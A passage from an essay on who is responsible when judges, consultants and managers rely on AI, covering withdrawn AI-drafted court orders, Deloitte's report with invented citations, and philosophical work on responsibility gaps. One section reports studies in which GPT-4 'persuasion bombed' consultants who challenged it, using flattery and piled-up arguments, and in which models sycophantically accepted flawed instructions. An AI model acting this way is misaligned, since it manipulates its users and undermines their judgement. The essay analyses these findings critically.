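In both places, seeing the recommendation reduced judges' disagreement with it by about 6 percentage points. It usually made no difference, because the judge either already agreed with it or overrode it anyway. In Utah, judges who could see a recommendation to release someone without bail still required cash bail about 72 per cent of the time. These judges had real control and used it, unlike the insurance case managers who allegedly faced discipline for departing from a forecast.

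It is harder to establish whether judges used the PSA well, because when a judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Randomly assigning which cases include the PSA gets around this problem. Suppose 80 of every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows this figure, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. If judges release 60 of these 80 people when they don't have the PSA and 62 when they do, the PSA has spared two people an unnecessary demand for bail. Researchers can count the 60 and the 62, because these people were released and stayed out of trouble, so they don't need to know the 80.

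With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. The data were interim, so the final results could differ. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards.

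Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change what someone does, but even an accurate risk score predicts only what they will do if released without it. Two people can have the same high score even though one would commit a crime only if released without bail and the other would commit one either way. Bail protects the public only from the first, and it may make some people more likely to offend. A judge also has to decide how bad it is to demand money from someone who would have caused no trouble. The radiologist's flag involves the same kind of trade-off, between false alarms and missed bleeds.

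So a judge who uses a risk score still has most of the work to do. Utah's judges did it from a short file, without a hearing, and often with only a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. Their frequent disagreement with the PSA could reflect a considered view of bail or a habit of demanding it, and the trial data can't show which. A judge who demands bail out of habit has no more authored the decision than one who always follows the score.

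### Judges who copy

A judge who uses a risk score still has to write the reasons for the ruling, but an AI draft supplies them. Long before AI, courts had to decide how reasons written by someone else affect a ruling, because judges sometimes copy from the winning side's written arguments.

*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013) concerned a boy who suffered brain damage during his birth. The trial judge found the hospital and several of its staff liable in a ruling of 368 paragraphs, 321 of them copied almost word for word from the family's submissions. An appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that courts should presume that judges have done their job, and that copying is grounds for overturning a ruling only if a reasonable person would conclude from it that the judge did not consider the issues and decide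 them independently. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about the others. The Supreme Court then dismissed most of the claims for other reasons, leaving one doctor liable.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a city's recreation programme, but a committee gave the job to a younger man with less experience. The trial judge told both sides in a short memorandum that Anderson had won and why, then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city had a chance to object to the draft, and the judge's final version differed from it considerably. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a winning party's findings word for word, partly because lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it said even copied findings are the trial court's own, and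 a higher court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong.

On this view, a judge does not have to write the words of a ruling. Copying matters as evidence about whether the judge thought, and a judge who borrows 321 paragraphs after weighing them is in a better position than one who writes every word without considering the losing side's case. This standard is close to Walton's description of authorship, and it requires more of judges than Rule 11 requires of lawyers.

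But the test can only use what an outsider can see. A judge who copied a sound argument without thinking, and left no sign of it, would pass. Canada has good reason to set a high threshold, because appeals would multiply if every losing party could demand proof of what the judge was thinking. As a result, though, courts assume authorship in most cases without checking it.

The copying cases also had safeguards that an AI draft may lack. The Canadian judge knew that the text he copied came from people who wanted to win, and he had the other side's answer to it. In *Anderson*, the judge reached a decision and gave reasons before anyone drafted the findings, much as the radiologist read the scan before looking at the software's result. A judge who asks a language model for a draft may see its reasons before she forms her own. The draft won't openly take a side, so she has less cause to distrust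 it, and the parties usually have no chance to object before she signs.

### The orders by Judges Neals and Wingate

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. In June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer then pointed out in a letter to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier decisions. In July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

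The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who made them public in October. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual review.

If this is accurate, the orders easily fail the Canadian test. A judge who had put his mind to Wingate's order would have noticed that it listed plaintiffs who were not parties to the case. The orders also lacked what Walton calls acceptance, because nobody with the authority to turn these drafts into rulings had decided to do so. The judges may still have had a view about who should win. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so the outcome may have been his from the beginning even if the published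 reasons were not. This matters more in court than in most decisions, because the losing party is entitled to the reasons as well as the result.

The errors also revealed the problem. If the intern's research had been accurate, CorMedix's lawyers would have had no reason to write, and everyone would have assumed that the opinion reflected the judge's thinking.

It is fairly easy to say who did what. The intern deserves some blame if he or she knew about the ban, which Neals admitted he had communicated only verbally and has since put in writing. Wingate's clerk should have checked the draft against the case file. But neither the intern nor the clerk had the power to decide a case. Judges have relied on clerks' drafts for generations, on the understanding that the judge will read the draft, question the clerk about it and take responsibility for the ruling. An intern's use of ChatGPT explains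 how false quotations got into a draft, but the judge, who runs the chambers, is responsible for issuing an unreviewed draft as a court order.

The judges were therefore answerable, and they eventually gave an explanation, though to a senator and months later. Wingate had at first called the mistakes clerical. Accountability was weaker, because Rule 11 does not cover judges and the law protects American judges from lawsuits over their rulings. The parties could only ask for a correction or appeal. It is clear who should have read the orders, so there is no responsibility gap in the ordinary sense. The consequences are unequal, however, because judges can punish lawyers for a lapse that brings a judge little more than embarrassment.

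### Guidance for judges

The body that administers the American federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. It allows judges and their staff to use AI, tells them to verify its output, and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the judiciary revised twice that year, says that judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and advises them to discuss AI with any clerks or assistants who use it. That advice might have prevented the error in New Jersey, where the intern either did not know the policy or ignored it.

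Verification would have caught the errors in both withdrawn orders. The ban on delegating decisions is more about who authors the ruling, but it is hard to separate drafting from deciding. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case thinks the lawsuit should go ahead and asks an AI model to draft the ruling. The draft lets the age claim proceed but dismisses the forklift claim because too little in the complaint connects the worker's report to her firing. Another judge might have thought it was enough that she was fired three weeks after the report. The cases in the draft are real and the reasoning is sound, so the judge signs it.

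The judge would say that she decided the case. She did decide the age issue, but on the forklift she accepted a conclusion she might not have reached herself. If a clerk had written the draft, she could have asked why three weeks was too long, and the clerk might have admitted that it was a close call. A model can produce an answer to the same question, but the answer may have little to do with how it produced the draft. If the worker appeals, the higher court will examine whether the reasons are legally correct and presume that they are the judge's.

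## A manager and a generated report

Nobody can appeal against a consultant's report as they could against a badly reasoned court ruling, even if a government relies on the report when deciding how to treat people on welfare. In 2025, the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte gave a government department a report that contained errors made by AI. Letters that officials have since released show unusually clearly who drafted, checked and accepted the report.

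### The Deloitte report

Australia uses the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on welfare who don't meet conditions such as looking for work. Some penalties are automatic. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review whether the framework was operating as intended. CFO Dive reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

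In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its team had used AI in two ways. With DEWR's agreement, it used a tool based on ChatGPT to help analyse the system's computer code. At the end of the project, it also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

Deloitte described the work on the summary and the citations as "publishing related tasks". The description is fair for adding italics to a footnote but not for shortening an account of a court case, because whoever does that decides what readers will learn about the law.

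On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about several works that did not seem to exist, including a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that the report cited six times. Deloitte told DEWR that day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, according to correspondence that DEWR (2025) released. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted a judge in Deanna Amato's case against the Commonwealth of Australia. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

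Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review, and on 26 September the firm sent DEWR a new version. In a covering letter that DEWR (2025) released, Deloitte listed corrections to the footnotes and reference list, a revised summary of the Amato case and edits for clarity. It had also added a note about the AI tool that DEWR had approved for analysing code, but it mentioned no similar note there about the AI that had worked on the citations. Deloitte confirmed that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations, and DEWR said the substance of the report stood. The department has since issued a third version, dated 3 February 2026, with further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

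DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, which was a little over a fifth of the total. It also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, though Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR. The chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted in an apology on 14 October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the firm's earlier letter, which described a review in accordance with its policies. Perhaps the team checked the citations but a more senior check never happened.

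By December the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte, according to an Australian Financial Review article copied in amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The invented citations left no responsibility gap, because Deloitte's team had the sources and the training to check them, and the firm owed its client an explanation, eventually gave one, and paid some of the money back.

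### What the department could have checked

On 1 July, three days before delivery, a DEWR official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems in the draft. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers; none was about whether the cited works existed. Under the official's timetable, the department had until the end of the next day to send any other comments.

After the journalist's enquiry, somebody, apparently at DEWR, checked each footnote, and more than a dozen of the cited works could not be found. The department could have done this before publishing the report, and it could have looked up the Amato order, since the Commonwealth had been a party to the case. But clients hire an expert reviewer partly so they don't have to do the review themselves, and an official with a day and a half to comment would reasonably assume that Deloitte's sources were real.

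Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the Associated Press that he recognised the invented book at once because he had never heard of it and it was outside Crawford's field. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* also quotes his complaint that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

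Deloitte's first corrections give this complaint some support. It replaced six citations to different pages of the invented book with the same real chapter by Crawford and two colleagues. It replaced an invented article about social security with a real one by the same scholar about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Deloitte said at the time that a few titles had not fully matched their sources. That may be true of an article by Terry Carney, which appeared under a similar title in the same journal issue. It is less plausible for the Information Commissioner article, which differs from the invented one in subject, journal and year. If somebody chose that source after the report was finished, the report's conclusions cannot have been based on it.

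The findings may still have been right. Deloitte had also examined the code, read internal documents and interviewed people, and may have based the findings on that work. If so, the academic literature did little to support them, and a reader who was reassured by the long reference list was mistaken about why Deloitte believed its conclusions.

The Carney article also led to a dispute that checking the citation could not settle, because both sides could agree on what Carney wrote and still disagree about what the system should be for. Deloitte had cited the article to support a recommendation to rebuild the system from flexible modules. An academic objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because modules would make it easier to add human assessment for complicated cases.

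DEWR asked whether the system was operating "as intended", which left out the larger question of whether the penalties were a good idea. The narrower question was legitimate, and the department can explain why it asked it, but people subject to the penalties had little say in the matter. Deloitte stated in the first version of a companion document, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), that it had prepared the review solely for the government and accepted no duty of care to anyone else.

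### Consultants who question a model

Deloitte's staff missed errors that they could have found by searching a library catalogue. Business recommendations are harder to check, and researchers have studied how consultants try to do so.

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and other researchers ran an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with access to GPT-4 did better than those without it at many ordinary tasks, such as developing ideas for a new product. But they were less likely to find the right answer to a business problem that the researchers had designed to be difficult for the model. The researchers called this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier".

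*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a later study by Randazzo and colleagues, suggests that questioning the model to avoid such mistakes can backfire. BCG consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts and GPT-4's replies. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* gives the number of consultants as 72, while the abstract of Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244. The 72 may be only those who tried to check the model's answers, which is how Walsh describes them.

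When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation. At first it added statistics and analysis. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it combined several kinds of argument, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

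The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Some of it happens simply because a consultant who asks a model to justify a recommendation is asking for arguments in its favour, and not because of the intention to persuade that the name suggests. The arguments can still mislead her, because she wanted to test the recommendation and got more reasons to accept it. Nobody can tell from a log of the conversation whether a consultant who then agreed was convinced, tired or right to agree. Current models may respond to a challenge differently from GPT-4.

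The researchers recommend that users check facts outside the chat and that companies use separate AI systems to criticise a model's output. Both methods would help catch a wrong sales figure. They would help less if the clothing company was wrong to focus on which brand to invest in, because a second model given the same question could start from the same assumption.

### Vague questions and flawed instructions

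Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied how models respond when a manager's request is ambiguous or mistaken. They wrote 30 business scenarios, ranging from long-term strategy to daily operations, and gave them to four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They tested whether the models noticed ambiguities, such as a vague objective or contradictory information, and whether the advice improved after human experts resolved them. They also gave the models flawed instructions to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong.

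The researchers used an automated evaluation, validated against human judgements, to score the advice on four criteria: agreement, actionability, quality of justification and adherence to the manager's constraints. Clearing up ambiguities improved the advice at every level of management, and adherence to constraints improved most. The models differed in sycophancy, with some challenging the flawed assumptions in their instructions and others tending to comply.

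Sticking to constraints and giving a good justification are useful, but a plan can do both and still pursue the wrong aim. The test of flawed instructions comes closer to detecting this problem, but it relied on a planted flaw that the evaluators would recognise, and an aim that is merely less good than another contains no such flaw.

Clearing up an ambiguity can mean making a decision. Ozturk Birim and colleagues note that management researchers have long seen vague language as sometimes useful, because it lets people with different goals work together. For example, a company may have promised to "put customers first" without deciding whether that means lower prices or better service. If a model prompts the user to specify which, somebody has to choose, and that person might be a junior manager who wants to finish a plan by Friday. If the model instead generates a plan based on lower prices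 without prompting the user, perhaps nobody ever chooses.

In one conversation, a manager could run into both sycophancy, where the model gives in too easily, and persuasion bombing, where it doesn't give in at all. The model could accept the premise of her question without comment, then defend its answer when she doubts it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show how often both problems occur together.

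### A plan to cut costs

A manager often has no correct answer to compare a plan with, whereas a radiologist may learn from a later scan that she missed a bleed, and a lawyer can look up a case. A company can follow only one plan at a time, so its managers never learn how the other plan would have turned out. The clothing exercise at BCG had a correct answer because the researchers had invented the company.

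The manager's question can also determine most of the answer. Suppose a manager runs a furniture shop's helpline, which takes 100,000 calls a year that cost £10 each. She asks a model how to cut the helpline's cost by 20 per cent. It drafts a plan to answer simple questions automatically and stop taking calls late in the evening, which would cut the cost to £8 a call. She checks the wages, call volumes and software price, and finds them all correct.

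Many of the calls are from people whose furniture is late. For another £300,000 a year, the shop could run more vans and prevent 25,000 late deliveries, each of which would have led to one call.

| | Calls | Cost per call | Extra vans | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | £10 | – | £1,000,000 | – |
| The model's plan | 100,000 | £8 | – | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| The plan with more vans | 75,000 | £8 | £300,000 | £900,000 | £100,000 |

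The vans would halve the saving, so a plan for cutting costs rightly leaves them out. But they would also spare 25,000 customers a late delivery, at a net cost of £100,000, or £4 per customer. By adopting the model's plan, the shop acts as if an on-time delivery were worth less than £4. That may be the right judgement if the shop is close to bankruptcy or its customers care mostly about price, but nobody made it if nobody considered the vans.

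The manager would have trouble discovering this by checking the plan, because it will save £200,000. If she asks for a stronger justification, she may get a longer argument for cutting costs. A year later the helpline costs 20 per cent less, and the plan looks like a success because everyone measures it by the aim she gave the model.

Unlike Susan, the recruiter, whose tool contained somebody else's criteria, the manager typed the aim herself. Zeiser could say that the plan expresses the manager's values, if she cares more about costs than about late deliveries. But she might have taken the aim from her director, who had written that "costs need to come down" after a bad month. The director may have assumed that she would consider what the helpline was for, and she may have assumed that he already had. Both are answerable for the plan, but neither has compared its aim with an alternative.

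Managers asked narrow questions before they had AI too, and a human analyst might have answered this one the same way. But an analyst who spent a fortnight listening to calls would have heard a lot about late sofas, and might have told the manager that she had asked the wrong question. A model with access to the call records might also detect the pattern, and some of the models that Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested did produce output that challenged their instructions. A model given only her one-sentence request has no information about the sofas. Its plan arrives in a minute, with headings and a budget, so she has little time or reason to reconsider.

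Even a manager who starts with her own view may lose some of it. Saumure and Meyer, in *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, asked people to write an opinionated message and then showed them a revision by GPT-4 that was more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially influenced what people wrote. A manager who mentions late deliveries in her notes could similarly end up with a plan that barely refers to them, although the study's participants were not managers planning a budget.

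### Praise and blame

If the helpline plan works, it is unclear how much praise the manager deserves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI creates a credit-blame asymmetry, in which users can deserve full blame for bad results but less than full credit for good ones. People usually earn credit through skill or effort, and a model can supply a good plan to someone who contributed little of either. But someone who passes on a harmful plan can deserve blame simply because she should have taken more care, and using a model doesn't remove that duty.

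Deloitte's team would have deserved no particular credit if the AI had formatted the citations correctly, but the firm deserved blame when they were wrong. One objection is that this difference between credit and blame has little to do with AI. A consultant who types her own footnotes isn't praised for getting them right, but she is blamed if she invents them. Many duties work this way, because people expect them to be done properly as a minimum.

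A different objection is that managers have always taken credit for other people's work. A director whose staff devise a good plan can deserve praise for hiring them, asking them the right question and choosing well among their proposals. On this view, the same should apply to people who use a model, and they lose credit for leaving out the judgement, not for using AI. If the helpline manager had compared the plan with the vans and concluded that £4 was too much for a struggling shop to pay, she would deserve credit for a good decision even if the model wrote every word. Spending a whole weekend writing the plan herself would earn her little credit if she never considered what the helpline was for.

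This seems right about what people deserve, but they may not get it. The director sees the same polished plan and the same £200,000 saving whether or not the manager compared the plan with anything. If he assumes that the model did the work, a manager who thought hard about late deliveries gets no credit. She may also have to defend a smaller saving if she decides to pay for the vans, so she has little to gain from raising the question.

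## Whether there is a gap at all

In almost every case so far, somebody was answerable. The furniture shop's manager and her director are both answerable for the helpline plan, Deloitte repaid part of its fee, a court ordered Feldman to pay MacMull's costs, and Judge Neals explained himself to a senator. Many philosophers would say that cases like these leave no responsibility gap, or none worth worrying about. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that gaps exist from people who accept that they do but see little cause for concern.

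### Practices that already exist

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that responsibility gaps exist. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for what a machine does to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then there is no fitting target, and it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

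With tools that advise, responsibility can usually be traced to someone, because a person has accepted the output. Giubilini reports two of Tigard's reasons for holding that person responsible. First, a doctor who uses an opaque system chose to use it, and should have considered its opacity when choosing. Second, people's own decisions are often opaque to them too, for example when an implicit bias affects them, and others still hold them responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) describes a similar argument by Johannes Himmelreich about control. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may not control a particular harm, but he controls the risk of it. Similarly, the company that gave Susan her ranking tool controlled the risk of a bad ranking, even if nobody there could have predicted where candidate B would rank.

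The other half of the dilemma is less convincing. If a debtor dies penniless, the creditor has nobody to collect from, but the money was still owed. A demand can be reasonable even if nobody can meet it, so Tigard needs a further reason to call this demand a mistake.

Tigard's comparison with implicit bias also doesn't show that a decision Susan bases on her tool is attributable to her. If she prefers A because of a bias she doesn't know about, she may be unable to explain her choice, but the bias is still hers. A weight of 0.6 that a software company put into her tool is not part of her character in the same way. The comparison does give us a reason to demand an explanation from her in both cases.

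Oimann and Tollon place Tigard in a tradition that began with P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson thought people are responsible because of how others hold them responsible, through attitudes such as resentment. If responsibility consists of social practices that adapt, those practices can probably adapt to AI. *Find the Gap* agrees that the practices are flexible, and that people hold one another responsible despite frequent gaps in knowledge and control. But it objects that Tigard doesn't clearly explain what justifies the practices. This matters because a flexible practice can adapt by blaming whoever is easiest to blame.

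*Find the Gap* takes its justification from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. On this view, a rejected applicant has good reason to ask the recruiter what "high performer" means even if she has no idea, because the question might prompt her to check the definition before she next uses the tool. That is a good argument for treating her as answerable. But the question would make her more responsible by getting her to make a judgement she hadn't made when she rejected him.

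### Whether a gap would be a problem

Peter Königs grants that gaps may arise but denies that they should trouble us much. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, a reply to a 2022 article by Königs, Champagne (2025) reports that Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to explain why autonomous machines create them and why it would be bad if they did.

Königs argues that a gap can plausibly arise only when something goes wrong even though nobody was careless or malicious, since otherwise we can blame whoever was. This answers the most natural worry about gaps, which is that people who expect no blame will stop trying to prevent harm. An engineer who stops trying is careless and therefore to blame, so the incentive to be careful remains.

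The complaint that the idea of a responsibility gap is unclear has some support. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares philosophers' definitions, calls the current concept defective, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones.

Champagne replies that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition. He thinks "responsibility gap" is like "calamity", which, unlike "hurricane", applies only to something that troubles somebody. He argues that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it is bad to be unable to. This shows at most that every gap is bad to some degree, which Königs could accept while giving it little weight. The reply is also of limited use to anyone who worries about recruiters and doctors, because Champagne thinks gaps arise only from machines with autonomy in a strict sense close to free will, and he says nobody has built one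 yet.

The incentive argument works only if people know what counts as careless, a weakness that Champagne does not discuss. A lawyer knows that filing an invented case is careless, because courts fine people for it. Nobody has fined the warehouse worker's lawyer for failing to ask whether a stronger case could be built on the forklift than on her client's age, and no professional standard clearly requires a recruiter to question a vendor's definition of a high performer. People can take all the care expected of them without asking these questions, so the threat of blame gives them little reason to ask.

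### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, far too many people are responsible, whereas the usual worry is that too few are. His argument depends on what he calls strict moral answerability. On this view, a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if they had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

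This explains why the lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child owes the family an answer. Kiener supports this view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach and you fail to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. Similarly, once the driver has hit the child, part of the next best thing is to tell the family what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. It would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

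Kiener then applies this to AI. Suppose Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole crash, however many others share responsibility. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may be answerable too. An engineer whose faulty backup system never switched on is not answerable, because that system contributed nothing to the crash.

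Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. There are too many people to hold all of them responsible, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But he also says that people who contributed more have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first, which would make the choice less arbitrary. The court in Kansas found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, then punished four of them according to their roles. A case with five hundred engineers would be harder, but for much the same reasons that large lawsuits already are.

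Kiener responds to the objection that nobody may deserve blame by arguing that a gap requires both a lack of responsibility and a need for it. If everyone who contributed to a harm gave a proper answer, he doesn't see why we would also need someone to blame, unless their answers revealed a fault.

The best reply is that these people might be unable to justify the ranking. Suppose B complains that A was ranked first. An engineer explains how the company trained the model, a director explains why the firm bought it, and Susan explains that she had too many applications to read. Each has truthfully answered for their own conduct, but none has told B why experience should count for 0.6. Kiener says an answer can be very short, and that a person can be answerable without being able to give a detailed account of what happened. Most philosophers who write about answerability require that the action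 reflect the person's judgement. Kiener drops this requirement so that the lorry driver counts as answerable, so on his theory everyone involved can be answerable for a decision that reflects nobody's judgement.

Kiener's condition may not cover B's complaint, because it applies to harms that people have a duty to guard against. Recruiters have a duty to guard against discrimination, but if 0.6 and 0.3 are both reasonable weights, it is doubtful that anyone had a duty to guard against B losing to A. Kiener offers the condition as sufficient, not necessary, so Susan could still be answerable to B on other grounds, but he would have to say what they are.

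### Many hands and collective agents

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap is one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency we think AI has. If we are looking for responsible individuals, it is the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result that many people contributed to. If we give up looking for individuals, we have to accept that collectives such as companies can be responsible.

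When nobody made a judgement, the reason is often that many hands were involved and each person left it to someone else. The helpline manager assumed that her director had thought about what the helpline was for, and he assumed that she would. Similarly, a software company might expect each hospital to choose its own threshold for a flag, while the hospital trusts the company's default.

The warehouse lawyer's case is harder to explain as the sum of many people's contributions, because those contributions don't add up to a decision about which argument was better. Thousands of people helped build the AI model that drafted her brief, but none of them made even a small part of the decision to lead with her client's age. The worker's only lawyer read the whole brief and never considered leading with the forklift.

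Christian List, Philip Pettit and others who work on group agency have shown that a collective can make a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose a firm's three directors agree to buy a hiring tool only if its predictions are accurate enough and its definition of a high performer suits the firm.

| Director | Accurate enough? | Right definition? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
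| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions separately and act on the results, the firm buys the tool, although two of the three think it shouldn't. Calling this Ben's decision or Cara's would be misleading. But the firm has considered the definition, and it can give its reasons to a rejected applicant.

A decision can have an author even if we can't point to an individual who fully endorses it. This helps in cases where a firm considered the question. Walton's firm bought a tool without looking at the definition inside it. The firm can be held to account for that, but treating the firm as an agent doesn't supply a judgement it never made.

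### If the sceptics are right about accountability

Even if these arguments show that someone is always accountable for a bad outcome, meaning that others may fairly blame them, sanction them or make them pay, one could still object that nobody made the judgement.

Imagine a university loses some exam scripts and gives every student a mark of 60. The registrar who lost them is to blame. She apologises, and the university refunds some fees. A student who complains has found someone answerable and someone accountable, but she still doesn't have a mark that reflects anyone's opinion of her work, and it doesn't help much if 60 is what she would have got.

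A sceptic can reply that the registrar is responsible for the missing judgement, so there is no gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from looking ahead to determine what someone ought to do. The sceptic is right about past fault, since whoever should have thought about the weights, the threshold or the aim is at fault for not doing so. But identifying that person doesn't get the thinking done. "Responsibility gap" is a poor name for this problem if it suggests that nobody is to blame, because the thing missing is what Zeiser calls attributability.

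Giubilini's discussion of medicine shows that an action can also be attributable to a doctor without the doctor owing a professional explanation for it. He describes a doctor who refuses a late abortion because of his own moral views, in a place where the law doesn't allow one. The refusal is attributable to him, and people may admire or condemn him for it, but he owes no professional explanation because he had no professional duty to provide the abortion. Giubilini concludes that anyone who says AI leaves no gap in medicine must be thinking of a doctor's responsibility as answerability or accountability. A misdiagnosed patient is entitled to an explanation whether or not the doctor deserves blame, but this rules out a gap only if an explanation is all we want from doctors.

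How much we want from a professional beyond a good result depends on the decision. A patient who may have a brain bleed mostly wants it found, and few would mind if the radiologist had never thought about her software's threshold, as long as it was a good one. A defendant wants a judge to have considered his case, and a student wants someone to have read her essay. Job applicants are somewhere in between. They have no right to a particular recruiter's opinion, but most would object to missing out on a job because of a definition that nobody at the firm had looked at.

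Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps and think the issue is whether machines are built to an acceptable level of risk. They hold that either no one is to blame for a harm, or we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators. This is a sensible focus, but someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. For the radiologist's software, that means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bleed, and that judgement may be missing.

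### Blame that lands on the wrong person

The other surviving complaint is that we can always find someone to blame, but often blame the wrong person. Walton calls this person a moral crumple zone, a term from Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver, the operator protects the system and its makers by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control. Elish argued that blaming the pilots alone overlooks how automation had shaped what they could do.

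In a crumple zone, someone other than the operator deserves at least part of the blame, so it can't be a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves any. People may confuse the two because the operator looks unfairly treated in both. The recruiter in Walton's example is in a crumple zone if her firm blames her for a definition that a director should have checked. If nobody could reasonably have checked it, blaming her would still be unfair, but it wouldn't shield a director who deserved blame.

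In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a different way to misdirect blame. Someone launders their agency if handing a task to a technology or process obscures their own responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account when things go badly. One of their examples is an algorithm used to evaluate schoolteachers. If a teacher loses her job because of her score and asks why, officials can point to a formula that neither she nor they can inspect. But the officials chose the formula and chose to act on it, so they owe her an account of both choices.

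Agency laundering makes it look as if nobody is responsible when somebody is, so from outside it can resemble a responsibility gap. The teacher can't tell whether the officials are hiding their reasons or never had any. A court could find out by making them produce the minutes of the meeting where they chose the formula. If the minutes record a careful debate, the officials made a judgement and avoided answering for it. If the formula came with a software package, they may still be laundering their agency, and nobody has thought about what makes a good teacher.

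A company can tell a rejected applicant that the software ranked him objectively, which keeps him from questioning the managers, and then tell a court that a recruiter made every decision. In both cases, the company leaves out the person who chose the tool.

### A tool that is better than its user

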